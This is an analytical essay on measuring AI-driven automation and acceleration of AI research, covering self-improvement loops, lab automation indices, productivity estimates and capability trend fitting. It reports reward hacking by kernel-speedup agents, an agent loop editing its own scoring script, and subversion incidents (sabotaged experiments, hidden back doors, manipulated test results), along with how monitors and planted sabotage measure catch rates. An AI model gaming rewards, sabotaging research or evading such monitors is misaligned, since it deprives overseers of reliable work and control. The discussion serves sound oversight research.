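The accepted rewrites look like good engineering. The starting agent always refined its best solution so far. The final agent moves between five strategies, ranging from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries to improve its best solution with a different strategy. The starting agent also included its full history in every drafting and improvement prompt. The final agent includes a short summary instead, which made prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts allow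 more attempts when the budget is in dollars.

Another rewrite fixed a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But this kind of repair could raise the grade on that task without making the agent better at research, and a loop that can change its own scoring needs monitoring.

They also measured reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The agents had to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. A kernel counted as a hack if it crashed or lost most of its speed-up in a real training run. The hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With only 38 cases, the difference between the final agent and the human-built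 one is about three kernels.

### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

The outer loop used the human-built agent throughout the main run. The run therefore shows that an unchanging improver can find several improvements to another agent, but not that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement, which would make the process recursive. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a system that acts better, a training procedure that teaches better and an improver that has itself improved. It compares procedures from a common starting point with matched resources.

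Srikanth and colleagues tested the improver in what they call the ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent for another three. All six runs started from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The runs led by the improved agent got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but with only three runs each, they call the result inconclusive.

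Both averages are also very close to the 0.778 that the main run had reached, so about 0.78 may be near the ceiling for Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks. If so, final grades can't be used to tell a good improver from a mediocre one, and the number of steps needed to reach that score is a more useful measure. It would be notable if that number had really halved, but I'd want many more runs before believing it.

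In July 2026, the company Recursive announced a $410 million agreement to run its automated research system on Amazon's cloud service. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said in Amazon's announcement (2026) that the system's advantage "will compound" as its loops run. The ignition test directly checks this kind of claim and has so far shown no clear effect.

### Gains that did not carry over

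Other experiments found weaker transfer than AIDE² did. In *RSI-Env* (2026), the outcome depended heavily on the system's goal. A system aiming to improve its knowledge raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 82% to 88%, but got worse at the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond. Measuring only the targeted skill would miss such a loss. With the open-ended goal of becoming more capable, the system's SimpleQA accuracy fell to 77.2%. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, was 9.0% under the open-ended goal, 14.6% under a goal aimed at such tasks, and 18.0% when it also had benchmark scores to guide it.

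*Agent Plasticity* (2026) examined where self-improvement breaks down. Its agents kept notes and tools they had made for themselves, while the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stayed fixed. Gains often carried over only partly to less familiar settings. Agents with the smallest gains often failed to reuse relevant material they had already made, while those with the largest gains did reuse it but could still fail.

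### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

All these loops ran on benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the first deployed case, a coding agent. Google's Gemini models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and a database of earlier programs supplies material for the next prompts. The agent found a better rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

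The second result means that AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of Gemini, which it runs on, but the gain is small. Algorithmic efficiency has been roughly tripling every year, and at that pace the field gains 1% every three or four days. The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even eliminating it would have shortened training by only about 5%.

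It is unclear whether the savings have grown since. Google Cloud still reported the same 0.7% and 1% in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, and reports that it found better rules for managing cached data in two days, work that had previously taken people months. The paper gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Code that specialists have already optimised heavily probably has much less room for improvement.

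### Anthropic's training-code task

The same caution applies to a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

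Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because the task stays the same, but Anthropic does not say how much computing power each model used. The rise may therefore partly reflect attempts that ran longer or used more computing power. The test measures a skill that a closed loop of self-improvement would need, but it is not such a loop, because the faster code does not go into building the next Claude.

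In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if work of this kind took up half of all research time and became 52 times faster, research as a whole would go only 1.96 times as fast.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a more open-ended Anthropic project in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the same strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. People chose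 the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

The people and the agents had unequal budgets. Two people working 40-hour weeks put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The result shows that money can now buy a lot of this kind of research, which matters in itself, but it does not show that the agents' methods were more efficient. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

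### From a fixed model to a new one

A loop that keeps the underlying model fixed can try many ideas quickly. AIDE² went through a hundred agents in eight days, or about one every two hours. A loop that produces new frontier models can complete very few training runs because each takes months. It therefore relies on small trials to predict what will work at full scale, and those predictions partly failed in the weak-to-strong project.

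The two kinds of loop also have different limits. A better harness can only draw out abilities the model already has, so a plateau in AIDE² would not show that loops changing the model itself must also plateau. Early forms of those loops exist. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can apply experience from earlier scientific tasks to new ones, describes a system called SIA that can update both its harness and its model's weights. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already create or select better training data for their successors.

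Gains from improving a harness can carry over, at least in part, to stronger models. Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting and final harnesses on two stronger models, with a budget of $20 a run. On ALE-Bench, both models scored higher with the final harness. With it, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash reached 1,858, above the 1,796 that the much stronger Claude Fable 5 reached with the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, however, the final harness raised Fable 5's score by less than one standard error. Better models may already do some of what a better harness adds to weaker ones. If so, part of each harness gain would disappear with the next model.

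A more informative experiment would apply the ignition test to training. Two successive models would each get the same budget to improve the training method for a small model, over enough runs to average out the noise. Researchers would then check whether the newer model found larger gains, and whether those gains persisted in a much larger training run. Any large developer could afford the small-model runs, but the larger run would take computing power that the developer could otherwise use for its next product.

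## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Anyone measuring how much of a company's research is done by AI has to use accounts, timesheets, surveys and server logs instead of closed-loop experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for this.

### Fourteen metrics in four groups

| Kind | Metrics | What they could show | Main weakness |
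|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; AI alone against people alone and mixed teams; planted sabotage, to test oversight; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed performance | What AI could automate, before companies adopt it | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Which tasks AI helps with, and who decides | Answers are subjective |
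| Operational data | Researchers' time; defects in AI-made work, by level of review; subversion incidents | What happens in daily work | Privacy, disputed definitions, undetected cases |
| Organisational data | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; compute by use; capital share of spending; what AI may do without approval | How a company reorganises itself around AI | Prices, funding and strategy move the same figures |

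AI behaviour is misaligned when it departs from what the developers intended, as in sabotage or cheating on a test. Several of the metrics concern oversight (whether people can still follow and correct what AI systems do) more than automation.

Many of the metrics are lagging indicators, and some can mislead. For example, a shrinking research staff would suggest that AI is replacing people, but a laboratory close to automating everything might still be hiring. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each remaining person more productive.

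### The capital share of research spending

The capital share is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to computing power. It is based on the idea that when AI takes over work from people, money moves from salaries to compute. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, show how the metric works.

| Case | Compute | Staff | Other | Total | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
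| Starting year | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Company adds AI research agents | 1,200 | 300 | 100 | 1,600 | 75% |
| Company does a larger training run | 1,200 | 300 | 100 | 1,600 | 75% |
| Chip prices double, same work | 1,200 | 300 | 100 | 1,600 | 75% |
| Company adds agents and raises pay | 900 | 450 | 150 | 1,500 | 60% |

The share rises to 75% in three cases, but AI does more of the research in only one of them. In the last case, AI also does more of the research, but the share doesn't change. A breakdown of compute by use would help a great deal. If the company had added research agents, the extra operations would appear under internal inference, which means running models for the company's own work. Those from a larger training run would appear under training, and a price rise wouldn't change the number of operations.

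Companies already keep these accounts for budgets and tax, so Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly feasible. The accounts would also improve the rough estimate of θ, the extra research input that a gain in efficiency brings, because that estimate currently uses labour's share of the cost of training models as a stand-in. A broader version of the metric would count human labour throughout the supply chain, since even a laboratory with no staff would depend on the people who make its chips.

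### Where researchers' time goes

To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. Some categories cover traditional work (writing code, designing and monitoring experiments, analysing results, reading, and meeting colleagues), and others cover work with AI (prompting it, reviewing its output, and debugging its behaviour). The company would publish the average and median share of time spent in each category.

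A shift from traditional work to work with AI would be strong evidence of automation, but it would not show that research had sped up. Suppose a researcher used to write code for 20 hours a week and now spends 8 hours prompting and 12 hours reviewing. AI now writes the code, but the researcher has saved no time unless he or she produces more code in those 20 hours.

Time records can also show whether review is keeping up with the code being produced. If a company produces eight times as much code and its staff spend twice as long reviewing, each line gets a quarter of the review time it used to. The records would miss thinking done away from the screen, and an hour spent reviewing unfamiliar code may be more tiring than an hour spent writing it. Staff may also object to software that monitors their screens all day.

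### When AI subverts the work

A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a back door in code or manipulating test results. Chan and colleagues want companies to record what the system attempted, how they detected it, how much damage it did or could have done, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. More incidents would mean that the research needs more oversight, but would not show that AI is doing more of it.

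A company's count of sabotage attempts includes only the ones it catches, so it also needs to measure what share it catches. Suppose a company plants sabotage attempts in a copy of its systems and its monitors catch 80% of them. If the monitors also catch 40 real attempts that year, the true number is probably around 50. If they catch 30 real attempts the next year but only 50% of the planted ones, the true number is probably around 60. The published count would then have fallen even though the number of attempts had probably risen. Both estimates are too low if real attempts are harder to spot than planted ones.

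Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked over a billion of their decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. A blocked action may be an honest mistake, so these numbers measure the monitors' workload rather than the amount of subversion. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it began with six.

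### How much of the code AI writes

The figure companies publish most readily is the share of code that AI writes. Alphabet told investors on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that AI generated 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic puts its share at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic counts lines merged into its production code that its records can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code. Because the figure depends on which code is counted, a comparison between Google and Anthropic means little unless both count the same way.

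The larger problem is that AI makes code easier to produce, so people produce more of it. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand, as before, and AI adds 900 lines of charts and throwaway tools, AI writes 90% of the code but the engineer's main work goes no faster. For this reason Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, guessed in October 2025 that having AI write 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive.

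A share also cannot exceed 100%, so it has little room to rise once AI does most of the work, which may be when change matters most. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when each contributor merged 2.5 times as much code as in earlier years. That multiple rose to 5.8 in the next quarter and 8 in the one after, while the share of code written by AI could rise only a little.

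### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. Its scale, taken from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

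Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including messages on Slack, and its own models made the ratings. They put 26% of the company's AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. (The Indian Express gives the starting point as 1% in March.)

Steady progress could produce a rise as steep as 1% to 26% in six months. Suppose that the degree to which AI can handle a task varies between tasks along a bell curve, and that AL4 is a fixed threshold. Moving the whole curve by 1.7 standard deviations takes the share of tasks above the threshold from 1% to 26%. Another move of the same size takes it to about 85%, and the one after that adds less than 15 points. The index would appear to accelerate and then stall even though AI was improving at a constant rate. The 26% is therefore better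 evidence of where Anthropic is now than of how quickly progress is speeding up.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses in its measurement: the lack of a standard method, and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A model that always overrates AI's contribution by the same amount would distort the measured level more than the trend. But if a newer model does the rating each time, differences between the models' ratings could be mistaken for changes in the work. Human raters could check for this by scoring a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's answers.

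Anthropic also published a small part of the compute breakdown that Chan and colleagues want. In one week of July, about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself drove, the share was 12%. When work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so both figures may be too low. They do not show how compute was split between internal agents and training, which would reveal more about automation.

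### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI used a milestone instead of an index. In early September 2026 it published *Research acceleration*, an update on its efforts to automate research. The post said that, by OpenAI's own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions the update.

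The strength of the claim depends heavily on how much help the system needs. In the company records that Naam cites, OpenAI's models failed at or needed help with about one in five tasks that take roughly 15 minutes. They probably need more help with tasks that take days.

A human intervention can range from a one-line correction to taking over a failing task. If a task takes a person eight hours and an agent needs ten minutes of help with it, the agent has saved nearly all that time. If the person must first spend three hours working out what the agent did, it has saved at most five hours. The most useful addition to OpenAI's claim would be the number of human minutes spent per completed task, counting time spent on tasks that failed.

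### What staff believe about their own speed

Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them work is easy, and it covers the parts of the job that code counts miss, but people are bad at judging this. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR let open-source developers use AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 19% slower.

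That trial tested tools that are now far out of date, and inexperience with AI explains part of the slowdown, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed today. The gap between the effect people believed AI had and the measured effect is harder to dismiss. The gains of up to twofold in METR's 2026 survey are also only what people believed. By then, according to Kwa, so many developers preferred to work with AI that METR could not run another randomised trial to check. The people least willing to give up AI are presumably those who gain most from it, so a trial without them would probably understate the benefit.

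Surveys inside companies have further problems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR replied that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A small sample is especially a problem when the reassuring result is that nobody said yes. If none of the 15 people in a hypothetical survey said yes, the true share in the whole company could still be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level.

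METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration without full automation. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

In a March 2026 poll, 130people from Anthropic's research teams reported a median fourfold gain in output with Claude Mythos Preview, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

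Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the original claim, explains that "four times" can mean several things. Suppose that in a 40-hour week an engineer using AI completes core work that would take 40 hours without it, plus extra charts and tools that would take another 120. The engineer can honestly report a fourfold gain, because the same output would take 160 hours without AI. But if the extras are nearly worthless, the company has gained almost nothing from using AI.

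Redwood prefers a stricter measure, serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster staff would have to do everything, from coding to meetings, for the company to be equally happy without AI. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that this figure was about 1.55 for Anthropic. Anthropic tried to word its question to exclude extra projects, but respondents may not have thought carefully about the distinction.

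Redwood also estimates how such a gain would affect AI progress. It calculates the speed-up in research by multiplying the labour speed-up raised to the power 0.55 by the growth in experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a fourfold labour speed-up makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Research produces roughly two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs produce the rest, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. By the same calculation, Redwood's labour speed-up of 1.55 makes overall progress only about 18% faster.

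The exponents are guesses, and Redwood considers quite different ones plausible, but its result is far below Anthropic's. Anthropic had said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40-fold if it meant the survey figure. Redwood estimates that it would take a little over fivefold. A company that overestimates the uplift needed could believe it is far from a twofold acceleration when it is fairly close.

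### From merged code to research output

Kwa uses data on Anthropic's code, instead of its employees' opinions, to ask how large the real gain in productivity could be. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, it gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, a period that includes the first year of rapid growth. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

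His simplest model treats research output as the product of code and everything else, each raised to the power of its original share of working time. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code produces 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

One might object that code is useless without more ideas to test. Kwa therefore varies σ, which measures how well extra code can replace other work. The answer barely changes, because the eightfold figure limits what else can be true:

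| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code were a poor replacement for other research work, researchers would move much of their time to other tasks, and they could still produce eight times the code only if coding became enormously faster. The time records that Chan and colleagues propose would show which row is closest to the truth.

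The result is more sensitive to the share of time that researchers originally spent coding. Kwa assumes it was half, but says this is substantially uncertain. His simplest formula gives a gain of exactly 2 if the share was one third, and about 1.7 if it was a quarter. His claim that the gain exceeds 2 therefore depends on researchers having spent a large part of their time coding.

The estimate also depends on a line of code being worth as much as before. AI may write longer code for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4, and Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write barely useful code because it takes little effort, or because writing it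 with AI is fun. Kwa still thinks the gain is probably over 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central guess, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

The gap between Kwa's and Redwood's estimates is easier to judge in terms of code. In Kwa's simplest formula, a gain of 1.55 corresponds to 2.4 times as much useful code. For Redwood to be right, an average line merged in 2026 would have to be worth less than a third of an average line from before. That would be a large drop, but not an absurd one, and Anthropic could test it by having engineers value random samples of old and new code.

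### The step that does not speed up

All these estimates concern individual researchers or one kind of work. A team can gain much less. Take an invented project that used to need 20 days, one step after another:

| Step (days) | Without AI | Coding 10× faster | All but review 10× faster | Every step 10× faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running experiments | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
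| Analysing results | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reviewing and choosing what to do next | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Team's speed-up | 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 |

Making the coding ten times faster less than doubles the team's pace. As long as review takes four days, the team can work at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It has already affected Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck once AI was writing so much of the code, and staff now have more ideas than they can pursue.

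The last column of the table is the more worrying one for anyone watching the metrics. Automating the coding changed half of the original working time and brought a speed-up of 1.8, while automating the review changed only a fifth of that time but raised the team's speed from 3.6 to 10. Chan and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which removing the last bottleneck barely moves the automation metrics but sharply accelerates progress. It is therefore more useful to know which tasks people still do than how many they do.

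### Why new data may not settle the dispute

In July 2025 CSET held a workshop on automated AI research with researchers from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Its report warns that better data may not resolve the main disagreement, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can both explain the same observations.

The rise in Anthropic's index fits at least four of the possibilities that CSET describes. AI may be doing a growing share of research, with each gain making the next one come sooner. The share may be growing just as fast while the research yields too little to keep the process going. AI may be automating only the tasks that are easy to specify and check, in which case the remaining tasks will soon limit the pace of research. Or people may keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so that people remain essential even though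 progress is fast.

Failures are just as ambiguous. When the workshop met, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted that the models would soon catch up. Even a company with full access to its own records can be unsure how much AI contributes. When METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared in November 2026, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quoted the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that AI was speeding up its research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

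CSET nevertheless thinks some indicators would help. One is whether researchers keep moving on to new tasks that resist automation, as the fourth possibility predicts. Another is how quickly AI progresses from engineering to conducting experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting research strategy. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the last two skills and warned that evidence of progress in them might arrive only shortly before full automation.

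Anthropic has since tried to measure one part of research judgement. It deliberately chose 129 moments from real work sessions at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. On 127 other moments, at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The trend between models is informative, but the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

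It also helps if forecasters say in advance what a result would mean. A Redwood Research post did this for the fourfold claim. If Anthropic's labour speed-up were that large, the post would forecast that AI will automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. Its guess is that some people at Anthropic would expect automation later if the speed-up proved much smaller than they believe.

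## Detecting and explaining a speed-up in capabilities

Work records and staff surveys describe how a company does its research, but they don't show whether its models are improving faster. To find that out, researchers plot capability against time, on a scale that stays comparable over several years, and look for an upward bend. They then have to explain any bend they find, because a new training method or a burst of hiring can also cause one.

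### One score from many benchmarks

Single benchmarks are poor yardsticks for this purpose. Early models fail almost all of a hard test and later ones pass almost all of it, so scores stay low, shoot up and then flatten even if ability rises steadily throughout. An index avoids this by combining tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out a standard method, item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The probability that a model answers correctly is:

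*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Software then searches for the values that best fit all the recorded results. It can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both of their tests. The table shows expected scores on three invented tests, all with *a* = 1.

| Test | Model with θ = 0 | Model with θ = 2 | Model with θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*b* = −2) | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
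| Medium (*b* = 0) | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Hard (*b* = 2) | 12% | 50% | 88% |

The easy test hardly distinguishes a model with ability 2 from one with ability 4, although that gap is as large as the one between 0 and 2. On such a saturated test, a few wrongly marked answers can also greatly change a top model's estimated ability, because going from 98% to 99% corresponds to a gain of 0.70, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%.

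The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI built a mathematics index this way and scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, which makes it comparable with the ECI. A model that scores 150 is not twice as capable as one that scores 75, but analysts can still compare how many points the frontier gains per year in different periods. Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, also covers the company's unreleased models.

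### From a bend to a slope ratio

The simplest way to describe a speed-up is with two straight lines that meet at a break date *T*:

score = *A* + *b*₁*t* + *d* · max(0, *t* − *T*)

The score rises by *b*₁ points a year before the break and by *b*₁ + *d* points a year afterwards, so the slope ratio is (*b*₁ + *d*)/*b*₁. If an index gained 15 points a year before October 2025 and 28.5 points a year afterwards, *d* is 13.5 and the ratio is 1.9, which means the year after the break brought as much progress as 1.9 earlier years.

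A small speed-up would be very hard to detect. At a ratio of 1.1, the index would be only 1.5 points above its old trend after a year, and two versions of the same model can differ by more than that.

The ratio also depends on where the analyst puts the break. Suppose an index rises at a steady 15 points a year, except that a developer finishes an unusually large model in month 6, which adds 6 points at once. An analyst reads the index every two months for a year, holds the earlier slope at 15 points a year and fits the later slope by least squares.

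| What the analyst assumes | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A bend at month 0 | 22.1 | 1.5 |
| A bend at month 5 | 28.7 | 1.9 |
| A jump at month 6 and no bend | 15.0 | 1.0 |

A trend line that gets steeper and a straight one with a single step up can both fit the same scores, and only later scores can show which is right. They will keep pulling away from the old trend if progress has sped up, but run parallel above it if there was only a single jump.

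Anthropic ran into this problem in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview. If the break in the trend is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, the AECI's slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it is placed at Claude Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The second ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came out only two months after Opus 4.6.

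The result also depends on which models are included. Mythos Preview scored nearly six points above the old trend, but Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, scored about one point above it. A fit to frontier models leaves out Opus 4.7 because it was weaker than Mythos Preview. That rule is defensible, since the question is how good the best model is, but it also excludes the evidence that the trend had not changed.

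All the models also need comparable dates. If an analyst dates public models by their release and internal ones by the end of training, the internal models move earlier on the chart and the line gets steeper. If a 15-point gain took 12 months but appears to have taken nine months, the rate looks like 20 points a year instead of 15.

### The bend of 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons (the length of task a model can complete), Epoch's own mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning coding tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a single straight line to a hyperbola.

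A flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a simple one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the early data, which for the ECI meant everything up to June 2024, and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the procedure. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can be mistaken for faster progress.

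Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

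On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real bend. The three measures that did bend rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

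Epoch AI links the 2024 bend to reasoning models, more computing power per answer, and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. AI was doing little AI research then. A slope ratio of 2 or more has therefore occurred at least once without a self-improvement loop, so a second bend would not by itself show that such a loop had started.

### What time horizons add

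A time horizon expresses capability in a more intuitive unit than index points. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Because horizons grow exponentially, analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line and a speed-up as an upward bend.

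The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 also had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier.

However, doubling the time horizon may not be equally hard everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

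Judging by the three horizons above, Fithian's correction would seem to strengthen the case for a speed-up. The flat stretch could create a false acceleration if models sped through it, but most of it lies between GPT-4 and o1, when doublings were slower. The faster doublings came on the harder part of the scale. Three models are only enough for a rough check, though.

METR now has too few long tasks to measure the best models, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. A measure like this will tend to fail if progress speeds up, which is when people need it most.

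Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons leave out much of the messiness of real work. He finds that in OpenAI's own workplace records, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

That does not show progress has been slow, because people give better models harder tasks, which can hold down their success rates. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not released records as detailed as OpenAI's.

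It is also unclear how long a horizon has to be before AI speeds up research. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, guessed that research at AI companies would go about twice as fast once horizons reached roughly six months, which it expected in early 2028. METR found a speed-up of about that size at Anthropic more than a year before then.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Public charts leave out unreleased models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to the scores of its unreleased models. They also saw data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, code, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

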